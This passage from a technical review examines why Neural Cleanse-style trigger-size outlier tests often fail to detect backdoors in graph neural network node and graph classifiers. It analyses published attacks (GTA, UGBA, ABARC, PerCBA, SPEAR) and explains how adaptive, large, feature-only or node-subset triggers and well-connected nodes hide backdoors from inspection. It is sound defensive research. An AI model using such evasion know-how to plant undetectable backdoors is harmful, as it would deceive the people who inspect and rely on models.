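For images, "all inputs" means all the clean pictures the inspector has. On a graph, it could mean every node outside class $y$, a sample of them, or only the kind of node that an attacker could reach, such as new accounts. Xi and colleagues' node-level attack instead replaces a subgraph and tries to change the labels of all unlabelled nodes within reach of it. A trigger's influence weakens with distance, so a search with this aim would usually need a larger trigger than a search that aims to change only the node the trigger is attached to.

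A small sample of nodes may be enough to find a trigger. Dai and colleagues used samples of 5 to 20 nodes to search for universal changes in models without backdoors. The success rate on other nodes rose with sample size, but only slowly beyond about 15 nodes. When they repeated the search with ten random samples of 20 nodes, the standard deviation of the success rate was at most 3.8 percentage points for any class.

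Confirming a success rate of 99% takes more nodes. If a trigger works on all of 20 fresh nodes chosen at random, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, it would have to work on about 300 nodes without a failure. The 99% threshold also makes the result depend on the few nodes whose predicted class is hardest to change, such as those with many neighbours.

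### Features and edges that are either present or absent

An inspector can keep the gradual adjustments of Neural Cleanse by letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1 during the search and rounding the values afterwards. But rounding can ruin the trigger. Ten words with a value of 0.3 each may together change the class, yet rounding to the nearest whole number sets them all to 0. In one of their methods, Chen and colleagues instead treat each value as the probability that the feature is present. They draw 20 random versions of the trigger and keep the best one that stays within the limit on features.

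For edges, Zhang and colleagues run the model on rounded values but use the unrounded values to work out how to adjust the trigger. So they always test a trigger that could exist, although the adjustments are only approximate.

A greedy search avoids fractions. It starts with an attached node that has no features, calculates which feature would help most, switches it on and repeats. Dai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use such a search. It suits the inspector because the number of steps needed to reach 99% success is the number of features in the trigger, and there is no $\lambda$ to adjust. It may return a larger trigger than necessary because it never switches a feature off.

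Together, the fractional and greedy searches can show how far off the inspector's estimate of the smallest binary trigger's size might be. Every binary trigger is also a permitted fractional one, so the smallest fractional trigger can't be larger than the smallest binary trigger. The greedy search finds a binary trigger, which can't be smaller than the smallest one. If the fractional and greedy sizes are close, the estimate is nearly right, provided the fractional search came close to its own minimum.

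The outlier test can also fail when the sizes of the smallest changes are whole numbers. Suppose these sizes are 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 6 for the seven classes of a citation graph. The median is 4, and since four classes have exactly that size, the median absolute deviation is zero. The anomaly index divides by this deviation, so it can't be computed, even though one class needs only a quarter of the usual change. Such ties are less likely with the measure that Chen and colleagues report, which is the smallest number of features that works for each node, averaged over the nodes.

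### One node at a time

The formula calls for attaching the trigger to one node, recording the prediction, and removing the trigger before going on to the next node. Attaching a copy to every node and running the model once would be faster, but the copies would affect each other's results.

In the five-paper graph from the start, attaching a new paper containing the word "neural" to paper E raises E's number after two rounds of averaging from 0 to 10/36. Attaching such a paper to each of the five papers raises E's number to 13/36, because some of the influence of D's new neighbour also reaches E. The trigger then looks stronger than it would be for an attacker who wants to change only E's label, so the search may underestimate the change needed. In other graphs, the copies of the trigger could weaken each other's effects instead.

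It can make a large difference whether all nodes must share one altered graph. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt and colleagues calculated how many feature changes a CiteSeer model is guaranteed to withstand. The average was 7 when each node could have its own altered graph, and 351 when all nodes had to share one.

Testing nodes separately doesn't have to be slow, since only the part of the graph within reach of a node affects its prediction. Dai and colleagues, who also linked their sample nodes one at a time, made their gradient calculations 30 to 59 times as fast by extracting that part first. On PubMed, the rate rose from 1.21 calculations per second to 71.38. At the faster rate, one calculation for each of the 19,717 nodes takes less than five minutes instead of four and a half hours.

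### Whether the inspector has a graph

All of this assumes that the inspector has a graph to attach triggers to. Someone who wants to classify the nodes of their own graph has one, but a website that hosts models for others may have only the weights, because the training graph might be private, such as a bank's transactions or a company's customer network.

The supplier could send the training graph along with the model, but then some nodes in $S_y$ may still carry the attacker's triggers. Sharing the training graph is common in node classification because, as Zügner and colleagues note, the nodes that need labels are usually already in the graph during training.

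A substitute graph would need features with the same meaning, such as the same vocabulary in the same order. Zhang and colleagues assume that a defender has a small amount of clean or public data, and they used 3% of the clean data in their experiments. Such data is easier to obtain for molecules, which are separate objects, than for nodes whose predictions depend on their surroundings. A trigger that is just large enough in a sparse substitute graph may be too small in the graph where the model will run.

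Chen and colleagues show how much an inspector can learn from the weights alone. They leave out the non-linear function between the layers, so that the weight matrices of all the layers multiply into a single matrix. Let $\tilde{w}_{c,i}$ be the entry of this matrix that gives the effect of feature $i$ on the score for class $c$. The best features for a node that is meant to push its neighbours into class $y$ are those with the largest values of

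$$\sum_{c} \big(\tilde{w}_{y,i} - \tilde{w}_{c,i}\big).$$

The graph doesn't appear in this formula, and the resulting triggers worked nearly as well as those from the greedy search. But the formula only ranks the features. The number of features needed to change a node's class depends on how strongly the node's own features and neighbours support its current class, so the smallest perturbation can't be calculated without a graph.

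## What happened when the test was run on backdoored graph networks?

Xi and colleagues ran their graph version of Neural Cleanse on four classifiers of molecules: a clean one, two with universal triggers and one with adaptive triggers. The universal triggers noticeably changed the size of the minimal perturbations, but the model with adaptive triggers looked much like the clean one. These models classified whole graphs and had only two classes, so the results don't show that Neural Cleanse fails on graph networks in general. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) later ran the test on node classifiers in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*. They also detected no backdoors, but none of the backdoors they used was a fair test of the method.

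### The experiment on molecules

All four models were based on the same published graph convolutional network. Its developers had trained it on 456,000 molecules from the ChEMBL dataset, using the results of 1,310 kinds of biochemical test. Xi and colleagues reused it to sort the 10,315 molecules of the Toxicant dataset into class 0, which has 8,982 molecules, and class 1, which has 1,333. They always chose the smallest class as the target, which here was class 1.

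The attacker in this scenario tampers with the pre-trained network. The user then adds a final classifier and trains the whole system on the new task, so the backdoor has to survive that training.

The three attacks differ in how much the trigger can vary. Both baselines use the same trigger for every molecule. In the first, the trigger is a small group of nodes that are all joined to one another and share one set of features, and the attacker can optimise only those features. In the second, the attacker can also choose the trigger's edges and give each node its own features. The third attack, GTA ("graph trojaning attack"), computes new edges and features for each molecule. When the attacker had 1% of the Toxicant data, the attacks succeeded on 83.5%, 86.0% and 96.4% of molecules respectively.

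Xi and colleagues took 100 molecules from each class and searched for the smallest change that would move them into the other class. They ran the fully universal, partly adaptive and fully adaptive searches on every model. They set the success rate for detection at 80%, which is presumably the share of molecules that a trigger had to move. Neural Cleanse requires 99% on images, but the two baselines' own triggers would not have met that standard, so a search that required it could have missed them for that reason alone.

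As expected, the minimal perturbations got smaller as the search became more adaptive. They also differed in size between the two classes in the clean model, which Xi and colleagues attributed to differences in the data.

With two classes, the anomaly index is always 0.674, so they needed another way to compare the costs. They used a one-tailed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers, here the costs of moving individual molecules into class 1 and into class 0. It gave these p-values:

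| Search | Clean model | First baseline | Second baseline | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully universal | $2.6\times10^{-9}$ | 1.0 | 0.18 | $5.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Partly adaptive | $5.8\times10^{-11}$ | 1.0 | 0.26 | $1.3\times10^{-13}$ |
| Fully adaptive | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | 0.17 | 0.084 | $9.3\times10^{-4}$ |

### Why a large p-value is suspicious here

In this experiment, a small p-value is evidence against a backdoor, although it usually means that a test has found something. The reason is the null hypothesis, the statement that a test assumes until the data contradict it. Xi and colleagues' null hypothesis was that the target class can be reached with smaller perturbations than the other class, which is what a backdoor should cause. A large p-value therefore means that the test has not ruled out a backdoor. Under every search, the p-values are at least 0.08 for both baselines and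 below 0.001 for the clean model and GTA.

The p-values can be turned back into differences between the classes. For every possible cost, the test compares the share of molecules that can reach each class at that cost or less. It then takes the largest gap, $d$, in the direction that contradicts the null hypothesis. Suppose 60% of molecules can reach class 0 at a cost of 10 or less, but only 20% can reach class 1. The gap is then 0.4. With 100 molecules on each side, the p-value is approximately

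$$p \approx e^{-100\,d^2},$$

which is about one in nine million for a gap of 0.4.

By this formula, the gaps for the three searches were about 0.44, 0.49 and 0.33 in the clean model and 0.38, 0.54 and 0.26 in the GTA model. Class 1 was therefore much harder to reach than class 0 in both models. The GTA model's gap was smaller than the clean model's in the first and third searches but larger in the second, so there is little sign that the backdoor made its target class easier to reach. However, Xi and colleagues inspected only one clean model, so it is unclear how much these gaps vary between clean models.

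Class 1 may be hard to reach simply because it is rare, since training mostly on class 0 can bias a model towards class 0. A backdoor that targets class 1 has to overcome this bias before the perturbation needed to reach class 1 becomes unusually small.

Both baselines overcame class 1's usual disadvantage, but the evidence is stronger for the first. Its p-value of 1.0 under two of the searches means that, at every perturbation size, at least as many molecules could reach class 1 as class 0. If the two classes were equally hard to reach, this would happen by chance only about once in 100 times. The second baseline's p-values, between 0.084 and 0.26, would be unremarkable in that case. They show that class 1 had lost its usual disadvantage, but not that it had become easier to reach than class 0.

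The first baseline was also harder to detect with the fully adaptive search, where its p-value fell from 1.0 to 0.17. That search can tailor a change to each molecule, so it depends less on the shared shortcut the attacker planted.

### Why this comparison would not work as a detector

Xi and colleagues used the test to check a pattern they had already seen in the sizes of the minimal perturbations, and it works for that purpose. Using it as a rule for flagging models would cause two problems.

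First, it would flag most clean models whose classes are equally hard to reach. Xi and colleagues used a significance level of 0.05, so if the two sets of costs had the same distribution, the p-value would exceed that level about 95% of the time and the test would flag the model. Their clean model passed because its class 1 happened to be much harder to reach.

Second, the test assumes that class 1 is the target. A real inspector would not know this and would have to test class 0 as well, by assuming that class 0 takes smaller perturbations to reach. This is mostly true in the clean model, so the p-value would almost certainly be large and the inspector would suspect class 0. The same would happen with GTA. The inspector would therefore suspect all four models, which is no more useful than an index that is always 0.674.

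Comparing the models is more informative. In the clean model, changing predictions to class 1 takes a larger perturbation than changing them to class 0. The universal triggers remove this difference, while GTA's adaptive triggers leave it in place. This is reasonable evidence that universal backdoors are easier to detect by perturbation size than adaptive ones, at least on this dataset. But an inspector would need a clean model of the same kind to make the comparison, and could then use that model instead.

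### What the experiment leaves open

The inspection covered one dataset and one model for each attack, so it can't give a detection rate. It also covered only graph classification. Xi and colleagues tested their node-level attack on the Facebook and Bitcoin graphs in a separate experiment. They measured how often it worked and how much it lowered accuracy on other nodes, but did not inspect those models for a backdoor.

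The Facebook graph and Fingerprint, one of their graph classification datasets, each have four classes. That would at least have let them calculate an anomaly index, although four classes are too few for a reliable one.

Xi and colleagues suggest that GTA escapes detection because each graph may have its own shortcut into the target class. This explains why a universal search would miss it. It less obviously explains the last row of the table, where the search could find a different shortcut for each molecule and GTA still looked like the clean model.

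Later work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that trigger inversion can find triggers for GTA's backdoor, even if comparing minimal perturbations doesn't reveal it. In the experiments described earlier, one of the molecule classifiers they repaired had GTA's backdoor. The triggers they recovered from it worked on every molecule, and retraining with them cut the success rate of GTA's own triggers from 99.02% to 2.04%.

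Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the model's internal representations of different graphs were, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Adding GTA's triggers raised the average similarity from 0.471 to 0.793. With three other attacks, it reached between 0.874 and 0.914. Adding triggers to the inputs of a clean model raised it only from 0.372 to 0.415. So although GTA's triggers differ from graph to graph, the model responds to them fairly uniformly.

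This isn't a detection method. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model has a backdoor, and they don't report trying to recover triggers from clean models, where a search might also find triggers that work every time. They also say that extending such defences to node prediction is an unsolved problem.

### How one result came to stand for a general claim

In *PoisonedGNN* (2023), Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues attacked graph networks that examine circuit designs. One network looks for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip, and another checks whether one circuit is a copy of another. The trigger is a chain of operations that cancel each other out, so it changes the graph without changing what the circuit does. The chain's length depends on the circuit's size.

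Alrahis and colleagues cite Xi and colleagues' finding that Neural Cleanse gives missing or incorrect results. They "expect to observe a similar behavior" because their own trigger also varies in size from one circuit to another. They tested two other defences, retraining and majority voting over sampled parts of the circuit, but did not run Neural Cleanse.

Their expectation is probably right, but not necessarily for the reason they give. Both networks have only two possible answers, such as "Trojan" and "no Trojan", so Neural Cleanse's outlier test could not flag either answer, whatever the trigger. The trigger is also less adaptive than GTA's. It repeats the same operation in every circuit and changes mainly in length, while GTA can choose different edges and features for each graph. A search for one short chain that works in every circuit might well succeed.

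*PoisonedGNN* also provides no evidence about node classifiers, because Alrahis and colleagues attacked only graph classifiers and left node classification for future work. They expected existing node-level Trojan detectors to resist their attack, since the added chain may be outside the neighbourhood that such a detector uses.

*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* notes that several of the proposed defences come from papers about attacks. The evidence here also comes from such papers, by Xi and colleagues, Alrahis and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues. Researchers who want to show that an attack is stealthy have little reason to work hard on improving the search for it. Their results are still useful for showing how a basic version of the test performs, but they don't show how well a carefully designed one could do.

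### A direct run on node classifiers

Dong and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on both kinds of graph network. For graph classification, their search added the same change to the features of every node in every graph outside the candidate class. The results resemble Xi and colleagues'. An attack that used one fixed subgraph as its trigger produced clearly different changes for the two classes. The results for Dong and colleagues' own adaptive attack, ABARC, were much like those for the clean model. The search detected the fixed subgraph without changing any edges, so changing features alone can sometimes reveal a backdoor that depends on structure.

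For node classification, they used Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr, which has 89,250 nodes in seven classes. Their search again added the same change to the features of every node outside the candidate class. They ran it on a clean graph convolutional network and on networks with four kinds of backdoor, and concluded that Neural Cleanse could not detect any of the backdoors. ABARC's results were again very close to those of the clean model.

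Dong and colleagues present these results in a chart and describe it in words, but they don't give an anomaly index, a threshold or the success rate that the search had to reach. Readers therefore can't check the paper's conclusion against the false-alarm rates expected with six or seven classes.

The choice of attacks is a bigger problem. The table gives their success rates on the same type of network:

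| Attack | Trigger | Cora | CiteSeer | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP | Fixed feature change | 73.80% | 40.54% | 50.42% |
| GTA | Adaptive subgraph | 95.94% | 96.40% | 95.24% |
| UGBA | Adaptive subgraph | 93.73% | 96.70% | 97.06% |
| ABARC | Adaptive feature change, with some edges removed | 95.94% | 99.40% | 95.85% |

GTA and UGBA, the "unnoticeable" attack that attaches a small subgraph to a node, both use subgraphs as triggers. Dong and colleagues' search changes only a node's own features and cannot attach new nodes, so it cannot find the attacker's trigger, and the trigger's size no longer limits the size of the smallest change it could find. The search might still have found the backdoor indirectly, as it did with the fixed subgraph in graph classification, but it did not. This failure is little evidence of how a search that can attach nodes would perform.

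ABARC changes many features. In these experiments it chose the 30% of a node's features that mattered most to the prediction and set them all to the same value. This was about 430 features in Cora and 1,111 in CiteSeer, though some may already have had that value. On images, Neural Cleanse stopped detecting the traffic-sign backdoor once the trigger covered about 19% of the picture. Features and pixels are only loosely comparable, but a test that looks for unusually small changes is unlikely to flag one this large.

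ABARC also removes edges between the node and dissimilar neighbours to reduce their influence on its prediction. The search leaves those edges in place, so it has to overcome that influence and may need a larger change to do so.

EXP's trigger is the closest to the white square on a traffic sign, which should make it the fairest test, but its backdoor is unreliable. It failed on about a quarter of the nodes in Cora, half of those in Flickr and nearly 60% in CiteSeer. EXP's trigger would not have qualified on any of the three graphs if the search had to succeed on 99% of nodes, or even on 80%. On Cora, the attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary nodes by 20 percentage points, from about 86%, so a user might have rejected the model after a routine accuracy check.

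None of the four backdoors therefore combines a small, fixed feature change with a high success rate, the case Neural Cleanse was designed for. The feature attack by Xing, Xu and colleagues described earlier comes much closer, because it fixes only a few feature values and usually works. Running the same search on models backdoored with that attack, and on a few dozen clean models trained on the same graph, would show whether the test works on node classifiers under favourable conditions.

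## Why can a node-level backdoor leave no outlier?

Neural Cleanse can catch a backdoor only if a small change sends every input to the target class while the other classes need much larger changes. In a node classifier, either condition can fail. Some of the reasons follow from the definitions, and others come from measurements on clean models. A few are still conjectures, because Dong and colleagues ran the test on node classifiers without including a backdoor suited to it.

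### Adaptive triggers

On images, the size of the attacker's trigger limits the size of the smallest universal change. That bound no longer holds if the attacker computes a separate trigger $T_t(v)$ for each node $v$. Let $\delta_{v\to t}$ be the size of the smallest change that moves node $v$ alone into class $t$. Then

$$\delta_{v\to t} \le |T_t(v)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta_{\forall\to t} \ge \max_v\, \delta_{v\to t}.$$

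The left-hand inequality applies the earlier bound to each node separately. The right-hand inequality holds because a universal change must also work on the hardest node. Neither gives an upper bound on the size of the universal change, so small adaptive triggers no longer imply that the target class is easy to reach with one fixed change.

For example, suppose the papers in a citation graph fall into five groups, each with its own code word. An attacker has trained the model to put an existing paper in class $t$ if a new paper linked to it contains the code word for the existing paper's group. One word is enough to trigger the backdoor for any single paper, but a universal trigger, which must work on every paper, needs all five. If a universal trigger for each clean class also takes five words, class $t$ is not an outlier.

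The inspector could search for a separate change for each node and average the sizes. This would find the code words, but it would also give a smaller size for the clean classes, because most papers take fewer words to move than the hardest one. The table uses assumed values of five words to move the hardest paper into a clean class and two words on average.

| Attacker's trigger | Inspector's search | Words for target class | Words for clean classes |
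|---|---|---|---|
| Same word for all papers | Universal | 1 | 5 |
| One word per group | Universal | 5 | 5 |
| One word per group | Separate for each paper | 1 | 2 |

It follows that the gap can close from either side. The claim that real adaptive backdoors escape detection for this reason is a conjecture, which Xi and colleagues offered for their molecule classifiers.

Some evidence from clean node classifiers suggests that nodes are easier to misclassify when the changes are chosen separately for each one. In *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020) looked for a few "anchor" nodes that change almost any other node's label when its links to them are flipped (existing links are removed and missing ones added). On Cora, an average of 7.9 anchors changed the labels of 84.2% of nodes. Two methods that choose the changes separately for each node reached 89.7% and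 86.1% with about the same number of changes. The difference was larger on a dense graph of political blogs, where the anchors succeeded on 43.1% of nodes and the separate changes on 57.7% and 76.9%. None of these attacks aimed at a particular class, so the figures don't show how much a separate search would reduce the changes needed to reach each class.

Attackers have good reason to use adaptive triggers. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, compared four attacks on PubMed with triggers of at most three nodes. The two fixed triggers succeeded on 30.4% and 32.0% of nodes, and the two kinds of adaptive trigger on 86.6% and 92.3%. The fixed triggers don't help the inspector either, because they fail on about two thirds of the nodes and the inspector's search has to succeed on 99%.

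Neural Cleanse is best suited to detecting fixed triggers, which need more poisoned nodes than adaptive ones to work well. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai and colleagues tested both kinds on OGB-arxiv, a large citation graph. With 80 poisoned nodes, two fixed triggers succeeded less than 0.1% of the time and an adaptive one 37.4%. With 2,400, the fixed triggers succeeded 75.5% and 85.9% of the time and the adaptive one 94.8%. (Another table in the paper gives only 61.0% and 70.8% for the fixed triggers in what appears to be the same setting.)

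However, adaptive triggers made for different nodes may have much in common. Zhang and Dai plotted the features of two kinds of adaptive trigger and found them far from those of clean nodes. They explain that a model memorises extreme features easily, so a trigger generator without constraints tends to produce them. If the same few extreme features activate the backdoor on most nodes, a small universal trigger exists. This is a conjecture, but one could easily test it by attaching one node's trigger to all the others and counting how many change class.

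### Clean classes that are already easy to reach

Even a small fixed trigger leaves no outlier if the clean classes have equally small triggers. Chen and colleagues measured how easily a single attached node can change the predictions of ordinary two-layer graph convolutional networks. They read the trained weights but didn't change them. They call the result a "neighboring backdoor", but it is a universal adversarial change to clean classifiers, since nobody had trained this behaviour into the models.

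The table gives the success rates of their best method for the hardest and easiest target classes in each graph. BlogCatalog and Flickr are social networks. This Flickr graph is smaller than the one Dong and colleagues used.

| Graph | Classes | Average neighbours | Features set on the new node | Hardest class | Easiest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 3 | 4 | 1 | 71% | 89% |
| | | | 10 | 98% | 100% |
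| Cora | 7 | 4 | 50 | 68% | 97% |
| | | | 100 | 89% | 99% |
| | | | 200 | 96% | 100% |
| Flickr | 9 | 63 | 50 | 90% | 97% |
| | | | 100 | 96% | 99% |
| BlogCatalog | 6 | 66 | 200 | 83% | 95% |
| | | | 400 | 94% | 99% |

On PubMed, ten of the 500 features were enough to move nearly every node into any of the three classes, and a single feature moved most of them. A backdoor whose trigger is an attached node with one feature could therefore reduce the number of features needed by at most nine, which leaves very little room for an outlier.

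On Cora, a backdoor may leave no outlier because the number of features the new node needs varies so much between classes. To succeed on 98% of nodes, it needs between 51 and 100 features for four of the classes, between 101 and 200 for two, and more than 200 for the last. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in that last class, with a fixed trigger of five features. If the other six classes need 55, 65, 90, 95, 150 and 160 features, the target class has an anomaly index of 1.6 and the test misses it. If they need 80, 85, 95, 100, 110 and 120, the index is 4.0 and the test catches it. Both sets of numbers are consistent with the published success rates, so those rates don't show whether the test would work on Cora.

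A clean class can also be the outlier. In *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network*, Dai and colleagues linked nodes to existing members of a target class, each of which had two added nodes to strengthen its influence. They too left the trained models unchanged. On CiteSeer, linking to one such member moved 98.3% of nodes into the easiest class, but only 17.1% to 61.8% into each of the other five. Even linking to four members moved no more than 94.5% into any of those five. Reaching 98% success therefore takes one member for the easiest class, which is clean, and at least five for every other class. An inspector who looked for outliers in the number of members needed could well flag the wrong class.

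These shortcuts exist because neighbours are real evidence about a node. Papers mostly cite papers in their own field, so changing a paper's citations should affect a good classifier's prediction of its field. Zang and colleagues' anchors were ordinary nodes with unaltered features, but they usually all belonged to one class, and 99.9% of the nodes whose predicted labels they changed were assigned to that class. On Cora, anchors chosen for one network also changed the predicted labels of 85.2% of nodes in a different type of network, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the graph rather than from one model's training. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) warns that a trigger that imitates neighbours of the target class can mislead a model trained only on clean nodes. Such a trigger is the graph counterpart of the airplane-shaped trigger that Lukas and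 Kerschbaum found in a clean image classifier.

Attackers also have less reason to keep a trigger small on a graph. A large sticker on a road sign is more conspicuous than a small one, but a new paper with only two words may look odder than one with the usual number of words. Chen and colleagues found that a new node with an average number of features was enough to move most nodes. An attacker who wants the new node to blend in may therefore choose a trigger about as large as the changes needed to move nodes into clean classes.

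Triggers in a node's own features can also be large. *PerCBA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets 60 of Cora's 1,433 features to 1 and then changes others by amounts computed for each node. Neural Cleanse's search may still find that a small part of such a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, as it did with several image backdoors, but for this attack that is conjecture.

### Well-connected nodes

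A universal change has to work on nodes with many neighbours, whose predictions are harder to change. A simple model shows how much harder. Take a linear network that averages each node's features with those of its neighbours once, and let $e_u$ be the evidence that node $u$'s features provide for the current class over class $y$. For a node with $d$ neighbours, the margin $m$ is the average of this evidence over the node and its neighbours, so the total is $(d+1)m$. An attacker attaches a new node whose features provide evidence $a$ for class $y$. The margin becomes

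$$\frac{(d+1)\,m - a}{d+2},$$

and the prediction changes to $y$ once this is negative, which requires

$$a > (d+1)\,m.$$

With a margin of 1, the new node has to outweigh 3 units of evidence if the original node has 2 neighbours, and 100 if it has 99. Yang and colleagues base their defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* on the same general requirement, arguing that a trigger has to outweigh the benign evidence with either many nodes or a few very influential ones.

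The required size of a universal change depends on the largest value of $(d+1)m$ among the nodes it has to move. If the search must succeed on 99% of nodes, hubs (well-connected nodes) can determine that size once they make up more than 1% of the graph.

This can hide a backdoor. Suppose every node has a margin of 1, each ordinary word on the new node provides 1 unit of evidence, and the attacker's code word provides 50. The last column assumes that the median absolute deviation is 10% of the perturbation size that a clean class usually requires.

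| Most neighbours of any node in the search | Words for a clean class | Words for the target class | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 199 | 201 | 152 | 1.6 |

The backdoor is the same in both rows. When the search includes hubs, the code word provides only a quarter of the evidence needed, and 151 ordinary words must supply the rest. The inspector can avoid this by excluding hubs, which is reasonable if attackers are mostly interested in poorly connected nodes such as new accounts.

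A code word worth more than 200 units would work on the hubs too. A trained backdoor's strength probably depends on which nodes the attacker poisoned. The PerCBA attack chooses isolated or poorly connected nodes and removes any links they have, so their own features determine the prediction. In a linear averaging network, the own features of a node with $d$ neighbours have a weight of $1/(d+1)$. A trigger learned on isolated nodes could therefore be much weaker on hubs, though this result is derived for a simplified network and has not been measured.

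The effect of degree also depends on how the network combines neighbours. If the new node receives a share $\alpha$ of the total weight and the other weights shrink in proportion, the condition becomes

$$a > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,m.$$

Plain averaging has $\alpha = 1/(d+2)$, which gives the earlier result. The next table shows how much evidence the new node must outweigh under other rules if the original node and everything around it each provide 1 unit.

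| Rule | 2 neighbours | 99 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one layer | 3 | 100 |
| Average, two layers | 4.3 | 197 |
| Sum, one layer | 3 | 100 |
| Kipf and Welling's rule, neighbours with 2 neighbours each | 2.3 | 81 |
| Kipf and Welling's rule, neighbours with 99 neighbours each | 1.0 | 14 |
| Attention that gives the new node half the weight | 1 | 1 |

With two layers of averaging, the new node mixes its own features with the original node's before passing them on, which weakens its influence further. Kipf and Welling's rule gives less weight to neighbours that have many edges, so a new node with a single edge gets more weight than well-connected ones. An attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbour. If it gives the new node half the weight, the number of other neighbours makes no difference. The same is true of a network that takes the maximum over neighbours,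 since one large enough value determines the result.

Measurements on clean models also indicate that the labels of hubs are harder to change. On Cora, the nodes whose labels Zang and colleagues changed had an average of 4.29 neighbours, and those whose labels they failed to change had 7.08. Chen and colleagues divided nodes into four equal groups by number of neighbours and found that changing labels in the better-connected groups generally took more features.

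The pattern is less clear between graphs. Flickr's nodes have about 15 times as many neighbours as Cora's, yet 50 features moved at least 90% of Flickr's nodes into any class, compared with 68% of Cora's nodes into its hardest class. Kipf and Welling's rule may explain part of this. For a typical node whose neighbours are about as well connected as it is, the rule requires about 11 units on Flickr and 3 on Cora, while plain averaging would require 64 and 5. The rest presumably comes from differences in the margins and in how informative the features are.

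### Searching for the wrong kind of change

The bound also fails if the search doesn't include the kind of change the attacker used, as in Dong and colleagues' tests with attached subgraphs. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, derive how a trigger shifts the representation $h_v$ of a node in a linear network:

$$\Delta h_v = \sum_u (\pi'_{vu} - \pi_{vu})\,x_u + \sum_u \pi'_{vu}\,\Delta x_u.$$

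Here $\pi_{vu}$ is the weight of node $u$'s features in $v$'s representation before the attack, and $\pi'_{vu}$ is the weight afterwards. The vector $x_u$ is node $u$'s original features, and $\Delta x_u$ is the change to them. The first sum comes from changes to edges and the second from changes to features. Attaching a node contributes to the first sum because the node's weight rises from zero. A search that changes only existing features can't affect that sum.

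The search may still find the backdoor by changing the node's own features, because the prediction depends only on the total shift. In the one-layer averaging network, this reduces the node's margin by $a/(d+1)$, so changing the class also takes more than $(d+1)m$ units of evidence. A code word has the same effect on the node itself as on an attached node, unless the node already contains it. This may be why Dong and colleagues' feature search revealed a fixed subgraph trigger in a graph classifier. But a non-linear network can learn to respond to a combination of nodes and edges that no change to one node's features reproduces. It is unknown how often trained backdoors rely on such combinations.

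Pan and Chen tested RIGBD, a defence for training graphs that drops edges at random and looks for nodes whose predictions change a lot. It reduced the success rate of subgraph attacks to below 15%, but SPEAR, an attack that changes only features, still succeeded on more than 60% of nodes on every dataset and more than 89% on most. Dropping edges changed predictions no more for SPEAR's poisoned nodes than for clean ones. RIGBD doesn't inspect finished models, but the failure has the same cause: it tests edges when the trigger is in the features.

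If an inspector allows every kind of change at once, smaller changes may be enough to reach clean classes too. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a few additional edges on clean models by also linking the new node to the neighbours of the node under attack. Success rates rose from 46–60% to 66–87% for six classes of Cora, and from 62–94% to between 90% and almost 100% on BlogCatalog.

It is probably better to run a separate search for each kind of trigger and compare classes only within the same search. This keeps the perturbations needed to reach the clean classes as large as possible, but each additional search adds another chance of a false alarm.

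### Backdoors that work only on chosen nodes

An attacker may care about only a few nodes, such as the accounts of one fraud ring. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* mentions an attack that can target arbitrary nodes without affecting the others. If a trigger works only on a set of nodes $B$, the trigger's size doesn't set an upper limit on the smallest change that moves every node into the target class.

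Suppose $B$ contains 5% of the nodes. A perturbation that sends 99% of all nodes to the target class must then work without the backdoor on at least 94% of all nodes, so it will be about as large as it would be in a clean model. If the inspector instead searches on a random sample of 20 nodes, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains no node from $B$.

Wang and colleagues searched every ordered pair of classes on images, and the same search works on a graph if $B$ is one of the classes. But $B$ could instead be a group of friends, or all the accounts that joined last week. The number of possible sets doubles with each node added to the graph, so trying them all is impossible.

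To avoid having to guess the set, the inspector could search node by node for nodes that are unusually easy to move into one class. But poorly connected nodes are naturally easy to move, so the inspector would need to compare each node with others that have similar margins and numbers of neighbours. This suggestion follows from the degree calculation and has not been tested.

A backdoor may work on only some nodes even if the attacker didn't intend this. On Cora, Yang and colleagues ran PerCBA on nodes from one original class at a time, and its success rate ranged from 44% to 73%. When they varied the target class instead, the rate ranged from 39% to 79%. If Neural Cleanse searched such a model for a perturbation that sends 99% of nodes to the target class, the perturbation would have to change the predictions for the remaining nodes without the backdoor's help.

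### When the test should still work

The test is most likely to detect a backdoor when the attacker uses one fixed trigger that works on nearly all the nodes in the search, including any hubs. The search has to allow the kind of change the attacker used, and the trigger has to be much smaller than the changes that the clean classes need. Those changes should also be similar in size across the clean classes, with a median absolute deviation well below 34% of the median, and there must be enough clean classes to estimate that spread.

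Of the four graphs that Chen and colleagues used, Flickr comes closest to meeting the conditions on the clean classes. Moving 98% of nodes into a class takes between 51 and 100 features for eight of its nine classes, and between 101 and 200 for the ninth. Suppose one of the eight has a backdoor with a fixed trigger of five features. If the other seven need numbers of features spread evenly from 55 to 97, and the ninth class needs 150, the target class has an anomaly index of 3.4. That is well above the threshold of 2, but with only nine classes a clean model would sometimes reach that threshold by chance. OGB-arxiv has 40 classes, so it would give a better estimate of the spread if its clean classes also need similar numbers of features.

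## What detects node-level backdoors instead?

Most defences for node classifiers search the training graph for the nodes the attacker altered, then train a model that ignores those nodes or learns not to predict their given labels. They don't measure triggers, so they avoid the main problem with using trigger size on graphs, which is that clean classes may be as easy to reach as the target class. Someone who trains a model on a graph gathered from strangers can use any of these methods, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't, because they don't have the training graph.

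A poisoned node is a training node that carries the attacker's trigger and is labeled with the target class. Trigger nodes are the new nodes that the attacker attached to a poisoned node.

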